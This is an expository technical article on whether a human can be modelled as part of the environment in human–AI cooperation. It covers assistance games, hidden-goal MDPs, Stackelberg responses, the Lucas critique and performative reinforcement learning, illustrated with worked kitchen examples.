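# Single-agent and multi-agent formulations of human–AI cooperation: when a human can be treated as part of the environment

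## The two formulations and the terms they use

Human–AI cooperation is the study of AI systems that work with a person towards something the person wants, such as a robot that helps to cook a meal or a program that helps to write code. To plan or train such a system, a designer needs a mathematical description of the situation that includes the person. The multi-agent formulation describes her as a second decision-maker in a cooperative game, and the designer solves for her choices along with the AI's. The single-agent formulation describes her as part of the environment. The designer takes as given some rule for how she behaves, and solves only for the AI's choices.

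The same task can take either form. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a human and a robot who make a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). The robot does not know which, and she cannot tell it directly. At every step, each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both earn a reward of 1 if they end up with the meal she wanted and 0 otherwise.

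Suppose the cook looks only at her recipe and the food prepared so far, and ignores what the robot has done or will do. Then she is part of the robot's environment, and the robot's problem is to infer her recipe from her actions and help. The robot might sensibly start with meat, which both recipes need, and then wait to see what she prepares. If she prepares bread, it adds a second slice, and if she prepares tomatoes, it adds more tomatoes.

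Suppose she plans around what the robot will infer. If she wants soup, she could start with bread, but the robot would learn little from that because both recipes use bread. If she starts with tomatoes, the robot can infer that she wants soup. Whether tomatoes are her best opening therefore depends on how the robot would respond to them, and the robot's best response depends on when she would choose tomatoes. She is a second player because, as Malik and colleagues point out, if a designer wrote her into the environment, the environment would change with the robot's own plan.

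### Terms for one agent

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation or history. The environment is everything that determines the results of the AI's actions and is not chosen by the optimisation. By this definition, whether a person is part of the environment depends on whether the optimisation takes her policy as given, not on how clever she is.

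The standard description of one agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving from one state to the next, a reward, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The agent can see the state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a three-cell corridor where the only obstacle is chance, since each step succeeds with probability 0.8. Entering the last cell earns 1, and γ is 0.9. The best policy is to keep walking right, which makes the middle cell worth about 0.98 and the cell farthest from the reward worth about 0.86.

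In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see part of the state. It receives observations instead and acts on its belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a sensor that reports which of two rooms contains an object and is correct 85 per cent of the time. An agent that starts at even odds assigns probability 0.85 to the left room after one report of "left" and about 0.97 after two. The agent can forget the individual reports because its belief contains all the information in them that is relevant to the future.

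In the cooking task, the recipe is the unseen part of the state, and the cook's actions serve as sensor readings. To update its belief about the recipe, the robot needs to know how reliable those readings are, that is, how likely the cook is to reach for tomatoes under each recipe. This knowledge is called a human model, an assumed or learned policy that stands in for the person during the AI's planning or training.

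### Terms for two agents

A Markov game extends the MDP to several agents, whose joint actions determine the next state and the rewards. In general, each agent has its own reward. In a Dec-POMDP (the "Dec" is for "decentralised"), all agents share one reward, but each sees only part of what happens and must act on its own history. A belief about the world is enough for a single agent, but not when there is a second agent whose next action depends on what that agent has seen. Finding a solution therefore takes far more computation.

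A best response is a policy that earns the most reward given the other agent's policy. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of policies that are all best responses to one another, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. When two agents share a reward, the best pair of policies is the one that earns the most. The best pair is always an equilibrium, because if one agent could gain by changing its policy, the shared reward would rise and the pair would not have been the best. But Garrido-Merchán shows that an equilibrium can fall arbitrarily far short of the best pair.

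### The assistance game

The game version of the cooking task belongs to a class now usually called assistance games. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it under the name in their title, CIRL for short. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the older technique of inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour.) Formally the game is a tuple

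⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩

with these parts:

- S is the set of world states, which both players see. In the kitchen, this is the food prepared so far.
- A_H and A_R are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) is the probability that the next state is s′, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible values of θ, the goal or preferences that only the human knows. Here it has two members, sandwich and soup. θ stays the same throughout the game.
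- r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward, which both players receive in full.
- P₀ is the distribution over starting states and values of θ. Both players know it.
- γ is the discount factor.

θ can be much richer than a choice between two meals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, suggest that in a coding task it could be a set of tests the finished program should pass, and in their own experiments, where an assistant helps to build a house in the video game Minecraft, it is the complete plan of the house, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities.

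Versions of the game differ in the order in which the players act. In the 2016 definition, both players observe the state and act at the same time. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human acts first in each step, so the robot can respond to her action before the state changes.

An assistance game is a Markov game with identical rewards, and because the players do not know the same things it is also a Dec-POMDP. It is a mild case, though. The only private information is θ, and the human has all of it. A pair of policies earns

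J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ r(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ],

the expected discounted sum of the shared reward, where π_H may use θ and π_R may use only what the robot has observed. From here one can do two different things with J. One can hold π_H fixed and search for the π_R that makes J largest, which gives a best response to that human. Or one can search over both policies at once for the best pair.

For Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best pair of policies represents the most that the human and the AI could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. They note that computing this pair is not the same as solving the game. The calculation also picks a policy for the human, which the designer cannot make a person follow. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) makes the same point about settings such as AI-assisted programming, where the outcome depends on what both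 parties do but the designer can optimise only the AI's policy. Like the single-agent formulation, the multi-agent formulation therefore produces only one policy that can be deployed, along with a prediction about how the person will behave towards it.

### Where the literature divides

Two years before CIRL, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) formalised much the same situation as a hidden-goal MDP. A user has a goal, the assistant sees the world and the user's actions but not the goal, and the two take turns. The user's policy, π, is one of nine entries in the tuple that defines the problem, so it is given in advance. The CIRL tuple has no entry for the human's policy, which has to be solved for.

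In a hidden-goal MDP, the user's policy gives probabilities over the user's actions for each combination of world state and goal. Fern and colleagues state that this policy need not be optimal in any sense. If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP, in which one transition covers the assistant's action and whatever the user does next. Because it does not know the goal, it faces one of several MDPs, one per goal, and the user's actions are its evidence about which one. Fern and colleagues assume a user without memory, but they call this a simplification that their framework does not require.

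One of their test cases was a program that offers shortcuts to someone looking for a folder on a computer. A fixed policy understandably seemed adequate there, since a person looking for a folder probably does not choose her clicks to inform the software. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who had other cases in mind, name the treatment of the human as the "key difference" between the two models and call their own choice crucial to modelling the human's incentive to teach. When π is a fixed entry in the tuple, no change to the assistant can give the user a reason to act differently. A designer could still write a helpful, demonstrative user into π by hand, but the teaching would then be an assumption of the model, whereas in CIRL it can be a result.

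The choice also affects the robot's inferences. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac contrast a human who acts as if she worked alone with one who anticipates how the robot will interpret her actions. The same action can carry different information in the two cases, because what the robot should conclude from a tomato depends on the cook's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted the sandwich.

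Later authors sometimes treat the two lines of work as one. Laidlaw and colleagues credit both papers with introducing assistance games, under two names. The grouping is fair in that both formulations have two actors, a common objective and a goal that one actor cannot see, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the hidden-goal MDP can count as a special case of CIRL. But the grouping obscures the question of who chooses π_H. *AssistanceZero* starts from a two-player game, then fixes a human model and trains the assistant as a best response to it, which leaves a single-agent problem that Laidlaw and colleagues call an assistance POMDP.

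Their human model depends only on the state and θ, and they cite the CIRL paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has that form. The corollary in the CIRL paper is weaker, because it establishes only that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the state and the robot's belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac likewise include the robot's belief among the inputs to an optimal human policy. Assuming that the human ignores this belief is convenient and may often be reasonable, but the 2016 result does not justify it.

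Both formulations remain in use outside assistance games. *AvE* (2020) models assistance as an MDP whose transition function includes the effects of the human's actions. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) starts with two agents, draws the AI's partner at random from a pool of pretrained policies in each episode, and averages over the pool to get the "effective environment dynamics" that the AI faces. *Moving Out* (2025), on people and AIs that move objects together, models the task as a decentralised MDP with joint actions and a single reward, but then searches only for an AI policy that does well across a range of human policies. To tell which formulation a paper uses, readers have to check which policies it optimises, because the name of the model in its preliminaries is a poor guide.

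### A kitchen with two jobs

The differences are easy to compute in a smaller kitchen, where a human and an AI share two jobs in every round, onions and plates. The team earns 1 if the human does onions and the AI does plates, 2 if the jobs are reversed, and 0 if both take the same job. Both know these payoffs, so there is no hidden θ, and the only unknown is how the human behaves.

Either way of splitting the jobs is an equilibrium of the single round. With the human on onions and the AI on plates, whoever switches alone brings the team from 1 down to 0, even though 2 is available if they switch together. (There is a third equilibrium, in which each cook picks at random, taking the job from the 1-point split two times in three. It earns 2/3 on average.)

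Consider three people who might work in this kitchen.

The *onion cook* does onions in every round, whatever happens.

The *switching cook* starts with onions, then in each later round takes the job the AI did not do in the previous round. She is a history-dependent human because her actions depend on what the AI has done, but the rule she follows never changes.

The *informed cook* learns the AI's policy before the shift begins and plays a best response to it. She is a policy-dependent human, meaning that a different AI policy would change her own rule of behaviour even before the AI made a move.

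Here is what the team earns in ten rounds under two simple AI policies.

| Human | AI always does plates | AI always does onions |
|---|---|---|
| Onion cook | 10 | 0 |
| Switching cook | 10 | 18 |
| Informed cook | 10 | 20 |

With the AI on plates, each of the three humans does onions in every round, and the team earns 1 per round. With the AI on onions, the onion cook collides with it in all ten rounds. The switching cook collides with it once, then moves to plates, and the team earns 2 in each of the nine remaining rounds. The informed cook does plates from the start.

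The choice between the two formulations comes down to three questions about cases like these.

With the onion cook or the switching cook, a computer only has to search through policies for the AI. With the informed cook, the human's behaviour depends on the AI's policy, so the computer must also work out how the human would respond to each candidate policy. This adds little computation in a kitchen with two jobs, but in larger tasks it can make a solution infeasible to compute.

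Someone who had only the records of shifts with the AI on plates could not tell the three humans apart, because the records would be identical for all three.

A prediction about the human that holds while the AI does one job can fail when the AI changes jobs. From those records, a designer might conclude that the human does onions, and every further shift with the AI on plates would confirm it. If the designer then moved the AI to onions, they would predict 0 points in ten rounds, but the team would earn 18 with the switching cook and 20 with the informed cook.

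## When fixing the human's policy gives a single-agent problem

A designer who knows how a human behaves in every situation can treat the human as part of the environment by averaging over the human's possible actions. The derivation is simplest when the human and the AI both see the whole state, there is no hidden goal, and the human's choice depends only on the current state. The human's policy π_H(a_H | s) then gives the probability of each human action a_H in state s.

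### Averaging over the human's actions

In the game, the next state depends on both actions through T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), but the AI chooses only a_R. To find the chance that a_R leads to s′, take each action she might choose, multiply the probability that she chooses it by the probability that the two actions together lead to s′, and add the products:

P(s′ | s, a_R) = Σ π_H(a_H | s) T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)

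The reward averages in the same way:

r̄(s, a_R) = Σ π_H(a_H | s) r(s, a_H, a_R)

Both sums run over her actions, so a_H does not appear on the left of either equation. The result is an MDP in which the AI is the only agent.

In the kitchen with two jobs, suppose the human does onions with probability p in every round. The AI earns an average of p per round if it does plates and 2(1 − p) if it does onions, so plates is better when p is above 2/3. For the onion cook, p is 1, so the AI should do plates in every round, and its best total over 20 rounds is 20.

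An optimal policy of this MDP is a best response to π_H. For any AI policy π_R, the game and the MDP have the same probability of each AI action and next state, and the same expected reward, at every state. Each sequence of states therefore has the same probability in both, and the value of π_R in the MDP equals J(π_H, π_R) in the game. Since this holds for every π_R, the same policies maximize both values.

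Garrido-Merchán states the general result for any number of other agents, provided that their policies are stationary, meaning each depends only on the current state and does not change over time. He calls this correspondence an exact reduction, because a theorem guarantees that it preserves the value of every policy and therefore the solutions. He contrasts it with a structural analogy, where two problems have the same form but the solutions carry over only under an assumption that often fails. His example of an analogy is the common claim that an agent who learns among other agents faces an MDP, which is true only while the other agents are not learning too and their policies stay fixed.

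The derivation still holds if one agent sees the other's action before choosing. If the human sees the AI's action before she chooses, π_H(a_H | s, a_R) replaces π_H(a_H | s) in both sums. If the AI sees the human's action before it chooses, as in the version of the assistance game that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study, her action becomes part of the state in which the AI chooses.

### Humans who remember

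The switching cook's choice depends on which job the AI did in the previous round. If the state contains only the food on the counter, π_H(a_H | s) has no single value for her, because the same food can be there whether the AI last did onions or plates. If the state also includes the AI's last job, she follows a fixed rule on this larger state, and the averaging works as before.

We can find the AI's best policy by working backwards from the end of the shift. This table shows the most the team can still earn, depending on which job the human is about to do.

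| Rounds left | She is about to do onions | She is about to do plates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (AI does plates) | 2 (AI does onions) |
| 2 | 2 (either job) | 4 (AI does onions) |
| 3 | 4 (AI does onions) | 6 (AI does onions) |
| 20 | 38 (AI does onions) | 40 (AI does onions) |

When she is about to do plates, the AI earns 2 points by doing onions, and she will do plates again next round. When she is about to do onions, the AI can do plates for 1 point, and she will do onions again, or it can also do onions, which earns nothing but moves her to plates from the next round. With three or more rounds left, colliding with her on onions earns more in total. She begins the shift on onions, so the best total is 38. A designer who left her remembered job out of the state and assumed she always does onions would put the AI on plates and earn 20, which is 18 points less.

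Garrido-Merchán extends his result to other agents with any finite memory by adding the contents of that memory to the state. In principle, the memory could include everything that has happened. Each round of the kitchen has four possible outcomes, so there are 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, possible histories before the last of 20 rounds. Treating each history as a state would still give an MDP, but far fewer states are needed if the cook remembers only one job.

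The AI may not be able to see what the human remembers. Suppose a distracted cook looks up from her work in half of the rounds, at random, and applies the switching cook's rule to the last job she saw the AI do. The AI knows what it did but not whether she noticed, so part of the state is now hidden and the problem is a POMDP. After one round on onions, the AI should assign a probability of one half to her moving to plates. If she does onions again, the AI can infer that she hadn't noticed, and the probability that she has noticed since then is again one half. The best policy is still to stay on onions, which leads to about two collisions on average instead of one, for an expected total of about 36.

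### A goal the AI cannot see

In an assistance game the hidden part of the state is θ. Malik and colleagues write out the transition for a human whose choice depends only on the visible state and θ. The chance that she takes action a_H and the world moves to s′ is π_H(a_H | s, θ) multiplied by T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R). Her action therefore changes the world and is also an observation for the AI, which updates its belief b by the rule

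b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) π_H(a_H | s, θ),

where ∝ means that the AI rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

Suppose the cook, who wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, picks her first ingredient at random from the units her recipe needs. For a sandwich, she starts with bread two times in three and meat one time in three. For soup, she starts with tomatoes half the time, and with bread or meat a quarter of the time each. A robot that initially considers the two meals equally likely and sees her prepare bread should assign the sandwich a probability of (2/3) / (2/3 + 1/4), or about 0.73. The probability would be about 0.57 if she started with meat and 0 if she started with tomatoes.

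Now suppose that she always starts soup with tomatoes. The same slice of bread then proves that she wants a sandwich, even though she makes sandwiches the same way as before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe this dependence on her whole policy as distinctive of assistance games. Fixing π_H therefore determines both how her actions change the food and what they are evidence of. Without knowing what her actions are evidence of, the robot would have no observation model and therefore no POMDP to solve.

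As Laidlaw and colleagues report, Shah and colleagues (2020) established in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* the general result that finding a best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving the assistance POMDP. In practice nobody has to compute the sums. To train their Minecraft assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues draw a goal house at the start of each episode and then sample the human's actions from a fixed human model. A standard single-agent learning algorithm can train on the resulting states and rewards as it would in any other environment.

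Every POMDP can also be rewritten exactly as an MDP whose states are beliefs. In the meal task, each state consists of the food prepared so far and the probability that the goal is a sandwich. That probability can take any value from 0 to 1, so the MDP has infinitely many states. When the goal is the plan of a whole house, the belief takes far more numbers to describe. Reducing the problem to an MDP therefore doesn't guarantee that the designer can solve it.

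### Suggestions that users may ignore

The assumption of a fixed human policy is in current use for AI systems that only give advice. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, model a user who accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise follows her own policy, π_u. Their main method assumes that acceptance is stationary, so that it may vary with the situation and the suggestion but not with the history. With a constant α, the averaging gives

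P(s′ | s, a) = α T(s′ | s, a) + (1 − α) Σ π_u(a′ | s) T(s′ | s, a′),

where a is the suggested action, a′ is an action she picks for herself, and the sum runs over a′. The AI's "action" is now a suggestion, and the user's habit of ignoring it is part of the environment's dynamics.

The best policy for the task and the best policy for making suggestions can differ, as Dieckow and Murena show with a task of at most two moves. Going left at the start earns 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. An expert goes right twice and earns 1. Without suggestions, an inexperienced user goes left and earns 0.5, and she would pick at random if she reached the second choice.

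Suppose the assistant always suggests the expert's move. With probability 1 − α she ignores the first suggestion and earns 0.5. With probability α she goes right and reaches the second choice, where she accepts the next suggestion with probability α and otherwise guesses. The guesses cancel out on average, so reaching the second choice is worth α to her. The total is

(1 − α)/2 + α²,

which exceeds 0.5 only if α is above 1/2. A user who accepts one suggestion in four would average about 0.44, which is worse than having no assistant at all. For her, the optimal policy of the averaged MDP is to suggest left. The expert's policy solves an MDP in which whoever chooses the second move is sure to get it right, and she isn't.

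Dieckow and Murena also state that suggestions optimal for the averaged MDP never leave the user worse off than she would be alone. This makes sense because in every state at least one action is worth no less than her own average choice, and suggesting that action cannot leave her worse off. The guarantee requires the assistant to know α and π_u. When Dieckow and Murena gave it wrong values in a simulated grid world, performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its suggestions.

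When the assistant does not know the user, it keeps a belief over α and the parameters of π_u and updates that belief after each move. An accepted suggestion is weak evidence if the user would probably have made that move anyway. At each step the assistant samples possible users from its belief, finds the best policy for each, and suggests an action from the average of those policies. This is simpler than solving the full POMDP because the assistant never makes a suggestion in order to learn about the user. In one hand-built grid, the assistant did about as well as one that knew the user's parameters when α was 0.3 or less. All the users were simulated and the environment was a toy, so the experiments support the mathematics more than any claim about people.

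A further test dropped the stationary assumption by making the user's acceptance decay exponentially, and it let the assistant choose to suggest nothing. The assistant learned to save its suggestions for the critical states. Decaying acceptance still fits the single-agent formulation, because the user follows a fixed rule and the state can include her remaining willingness to listen.

### A human who responds to the AI's policy

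The informed cook knows the AI's policy in advance, so if the AI commits to onions for 20 rounds, she does plates throughout and the team earns 40, the maximum in this kitchen. Suppose a designer builds an MDP by averaging over what she does when the AI does plates. The optimal policy in that MDP is plates, which earns a total of 20. The reduction is exact for the policy the designer wrote down, but the cook would not keep that policy with a different AI.

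The rule "she does whichever job the AI does not" would not repair the model, because it describes a cook who sees the AI's job before choosing her own. That cook and the informed cook act differently if the AI picks its job by tossing a coin in every round. The cook who sees the result always takes the other job, so the team earns 2 or 1 with equal chance and averages 30 in total. The informed cook knows about the coin but not how it will land. Plates would earn her 2 half the time and onions would earn her 1 half the time, so she does plates in every round, and the team averages 20 in total.

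When the coin flip assigns the AI to plates, the AI and the human collide and earn 0, but the same action in the same state earns 1 if the AI always does plates. An MDP has only one expected reward for each action in a given state, so no MDP whose actions are just the AI's jobs can describe the human correctly under both AI policies.

A history-dependent human takes her next action a_H with probability π_H(a_H | h), where h is the history so far, so she behaves the same way with any two AI policies that have produced the same history. For a policy-dependent human, the probability is π_H(a_H | h; π_R), where π_R is the AI's policy. She can behave differently with two AI policies even after identical histories, including in the first round, when the history is empty.

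Her behaviour can also depend on what the AI will do much later. Suppose the informed cook has to pick one job for the whole shift. If the AI will do onions in k of the 20 rounds, the team earns 2k if she does plates and 20 − k if she does onions, so she picks plates when k is at least 7. If the AI does plates in round 1 and onions from then on, she picks plates, and round 1 earns 0. If the AI does plates for the whole shift, she picks onions, and round 1 earns 1. The AI's first action is the same in both cases, but what it earns depends on what the AI will do in rounds 2 to 20.

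The designer's problem still has only one decision-maker. The designer searches for the π_R that maximises J(BR(π_R), π_R), where BR(π_R) is the human's best response to π_R. The human's way of responding is fixed in advance and the search covers only the AI's policies, so the human is still part of the environment as defined so far. But unlike an MDP, which reacts only to actions, this environment reacts to the AI's whole policy. Game theorists call this problem a leader–follower or Stackelberg problem, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds.

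*Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) applies this reading to an AI and a human who want the same thing but disagree about how the world works. The motivating example is a driver who gives too much weight to rare events and wrongly overrides a self-driving car. The car has the correct model and commits to a policy, and the driver best-responds according to her own model. If either of them fixed a policy that depended only on the state, the other would face an ordinary MDP. But when the driver responds to the car's commitment, the state alone is not enough to predict her next action, so the process is Markov only if the state also includes everything the car has committed to do from then on.

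The practical loss is the step-by-step method of solution. The table for the switching cook works because the best way to play the last three rounds depends on the earlier ones only through the state. With a commitment, a plan for the last three rounds can change what the human does in the first. Dimitrakakis and colleagues show that the usual step-by-step optimality condition then fails, and they construct an example in which the leader's best policy depends on which states it has already visited.

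The difficulty goes away if the human's model is correct. Dimitrakakis and colleagues note that the problem then reduces to an MDP in which a planner can choose both players' actions. The informed cook has a correct model, so a designer can find the best pair of jobs and commit the AI to onions, and the cook will do the other job because it is in her interest too. This MDP relies on her being a perfect best-responder, whereas the one produced by averaging works for any fixed human policy, however bad.

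Dimitrakakis and colleagues bound the loss that results when the designer wrongly assumes that the human shares the AI's model. Compared with the best pair of policies, the loss is at most 2γd/(1 − γ)², where d is the largest gap between the two models' transition probabilities, summed over next states. For γ = 0.9 this is 180d. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than 10 in total, and the bound is informative only if d is below about 0.056. It is therefore of little use for larger misunderstandings, such as that of the driver who grabs the wheel.

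Few people compute a best response to a machine's policy, but Dimitrakakis and colleagues treat the best response as the end point of a process in which the human adapts to the AI. It is therefore a more plausible model of someone who has driven the same car for a year than of someone on a first trip. The same person can fall into either class, depending on how the designer models her. If the designer models her adaptation step by step and includes what she has learned so far in the state, she is history-dependent and the single-agent reduction applies. If the designer models only the end point, her policy is a function of the AI's, and the problem is a leader–follower one.

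## Whether the human's behaviour changes when the AI's policy changes

A designer who treats a person as part of the environment makes the causal claim that the person would follow the same rule under a different AI policy, even if her actions changed. This is true of the switching cook but false of the informed cook.

### The Lucas critique

Economists faced this problem when they began to use statistical models to advise governments. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one economic policy may not hold under another, because people made the decisions recorded in the data with the old policy in mind. Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) notes that Lucas acknowledged the point was not entirely original, and that he was motivated by Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps's argument about inflation and unemployment.

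In a simplified version of that argument, unemployment is 5 per cent minus half the amount by which inflation exceeds what people expected. In years when people expect inflation of 2 per cent, unemployment is 5 per cent if inflation is 2 per cent, and 4 per cent if inflation is 4 per cent. An economist with data from those years would find that unemployment is one point lower when inflation is two points higher. But if the government holds inflation at 4 per cent permanently, people come to expect it, and unemployment returns to 5 per cent. The pattern in the data depended on people's expectations, which the new policy changed.

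Lucas therefore separated observed regularities from the preferences and constraints that produce them. In the kitchen with two jobs, "she does onions" is a regularity. The informed cook's preferences and constraints are the payoffs (1, 2 or 0 points), the two jobs open to her, and what she knows about the AI. These stay the same when the AI moves from plates to onions, and anyone who knows them can predict that she will move to plates. In an assistance game, the human's θ stays the same by definition, but π_H may be only a regularity.

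*Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* proposes a simulation method that addresses the criticism. Standard simulations changed the policy but left people's expectations as they were. The new method simulates different rates of money growth in existing models of the American economy and assumes that people form their expectations rationally. A designer makes the same correction by replacing the informed cook's recorded behaviour with her best response to each candidate policy.

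The repair replaces one assumption with another, that people know the new policy and respond to it optimally, and they may not. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, takes from Lucas the lesson that one has to understand exactly how behaviour changes, and points to behavioural economics for psychologically realistic descriptions. If a cook has always prepared the onions out of habit, that habit may predict the cook's behaviour better than the payoffs do.

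### A causal graph that includes the rules

Lucas's argument does not provide a way to tell whether a particular person's rule responds to a particular policy. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental test. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

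An ordinary causal graph has a variable for each thing that happens and an arrow from each cause to its effects. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each of these variables, which represents the rule that connects it to its causes. An arrow from one mechanism variable to another means that the second rule changes in response to a change in the first.

Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter lowers the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to notice, the mouse will start going left.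 The graph therefore has an arrow from the rule that sets the cheese's location to the mouse's decision rule. Moving the cheese in a single trial, after the mouse has settled on its decision rule, would change whether the mouse eats but would leave that rule the same.

To find the arrows, the experimenter takes each pair of variables, fixes all the others by intervention, changes one of the pair, and checks whether the distribution of the other changes. Further interventions separate goals from means. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. One is that every agent plays a best response in every situation the experimenter creates,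 which is a strong assumption to make about people.

In the kitchen, the mechanism variables are the AI's policy, the human's rule and the table of payoffs. The arrow from the AI's policy to the human's rule is the one that matters for the single-agent description. Suppose the AI normally does plates, and the experimenter can either override its job without warning in one mid-shift round or, before the shift begins, give it a new policy of always doing onions.

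| Human | One-round override | New policy for the shift | Arrow from the AI's policy to her rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onion cook | Stays on onions | Does onions throughout | Absent |
| Switching cook | Moves to plates for the next round | Does onions once, then plates | Absent |
| Informed cook | Stays on onions | Does plates throughout | Present |

The override distinguishes the switching cook from the other two, because only her rule depends on the AI's last job. The team loses 1 point with either of the others and 2 points with her, because she moves to plates just as the AI returns to them. The new policy changes the actions of both the switching cook and the informed cook, but only the informed cook has changed her rule. The experimenter can see this in the first round, when a fixed rule has nothing to respond to yet.

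A person can be an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense and still be treated as part of the environment. Imagine a cook who looks up which split of the jobs has the higher payoff and does her part of it, without considering what the AI will do. She would do plates here, but onions if the payoffs were reversed, so she adapts to the consequences of her actions and counts as an agent. But her rule would be the same under any AI policy, so a designer could safely average over her actions.

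The distinction also helps interpret an awkward result in *Discovering Agents*. When Kenton and colleagues apply their procedure to an assistance game, it assigns the human's and the robot's decisions to a single agent because the two share a reward. They attribute this error to the last step, which sorts decisions by owner, and believe the arrows between the rules are correct. The designer can therefore still use the procedure to answer the question about π_H, even if it miscounts the agents in a cooperative game.

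### Adaptation over hours and weeks

The test compares behaviour after any learning has settled. Kenton and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, measuring a rule this way would take infinitely many repetitions. A designer usually has a deadline, and a person whose behaviour stays fixed within an hour can still adapt over weeks.

Suppose a cook revises her strategy only at weekends, when she chooses the best response to what the AI did that week and follows it for the next five shifts of ten rounds. The AI has been on plates, and on Monday the designer moves it to onions. She stays on onions all week, so the team earns 0 instead of the 50 it would have earned under the old policy, and a one-week trial would show only this loss. From the second week on, she does plates and the team earns 100 a week. The new policy's total equals the old policy's at the end of week two and is 50 points ahead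 after week three.

The single-agent description is accurate if the AI will work with the human for only one week, because her rule for choosing actions stays fixed over that time. Over a year, her rule depends on the AI's policy, so a designer planning for that long needs a graph with an arrow from the policy to the rule.

The same point applies to the AI. A thermostat would still switch the heater on in a cold room even if someone had converted the heater to cool, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently for a heater that cools. Likewise, a trained policy usually does not change after training, but the training process adapts.

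The answer also depends on which policies the designer tries. Suppose the AI does plates with probability q in each round, and the informed cook knows q. The threshold is the same as in the AI's own choice of job, so she does onions whenever q is above 2/3. She would switch to plates at q = 0.6, but a designer who lowered q from 1 to 0.9, 0.8 and then 0.7 would see no change and might conclude that her rule is fixed. The single-agent description is valid only if her rule stays the same across all the policies that the optimisation might choose, which can include policies very unlike any she has worked with.

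Finally, the answer depends on which variables the model includes. If the designer leaves the AI's previous job out of the graph, the switching cook's "rule" is just the probability that she does each job in a typical round. That probability changes with the AI's policy, so an arrow appears from the policy to her rule, although nothing about the cook has changed. Kenton and colleagues describe the same effect with a thermometer. If the model includes the blueprint, their procedure labels the blueprint as the decision, and if the model leaves it out, the procedure labels the thermometer instead. An arrow into the human's rule may therefore mean that the state is missing something she remembers, in which case adding it to the state would remove the arrow.

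### Environments that depend on the deployed policy

When the human's behaviour changes with the AI's policy, the designer can still pose a single-agent problem by letting the environment depend on the policy. Machine-learning researchers first developed this idea for predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a forecast of light traffic on a road attracts drivers and makes the traffic heavier. They trace the concern about such predictions to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would invalidate themselves. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

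*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the idea to an agent that acts over time, and gives human–AI cooperation as a standard example. If the designer deploys a policy π, the agent faces an MDP whose transition probabilities P_π and rewards r_π both depend on π. The formulation needs only a function that maps each policy to the resulting environment, whereas Lucas would look for the preferences behind the human's response.

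Write V(π, π′) for the expected discounted reward of policy π in the environment that results from deploying π′. Two kinds of policy are then of interest:

- A policy π_S is *performatively stable* if it maximises V(π, π_S) over all π. It is the best policy for the environment that it brings about.
- A policy π_P is *performatively optimal* if it maximises V(π, π) over all π. It earns the most once the environment has responded.

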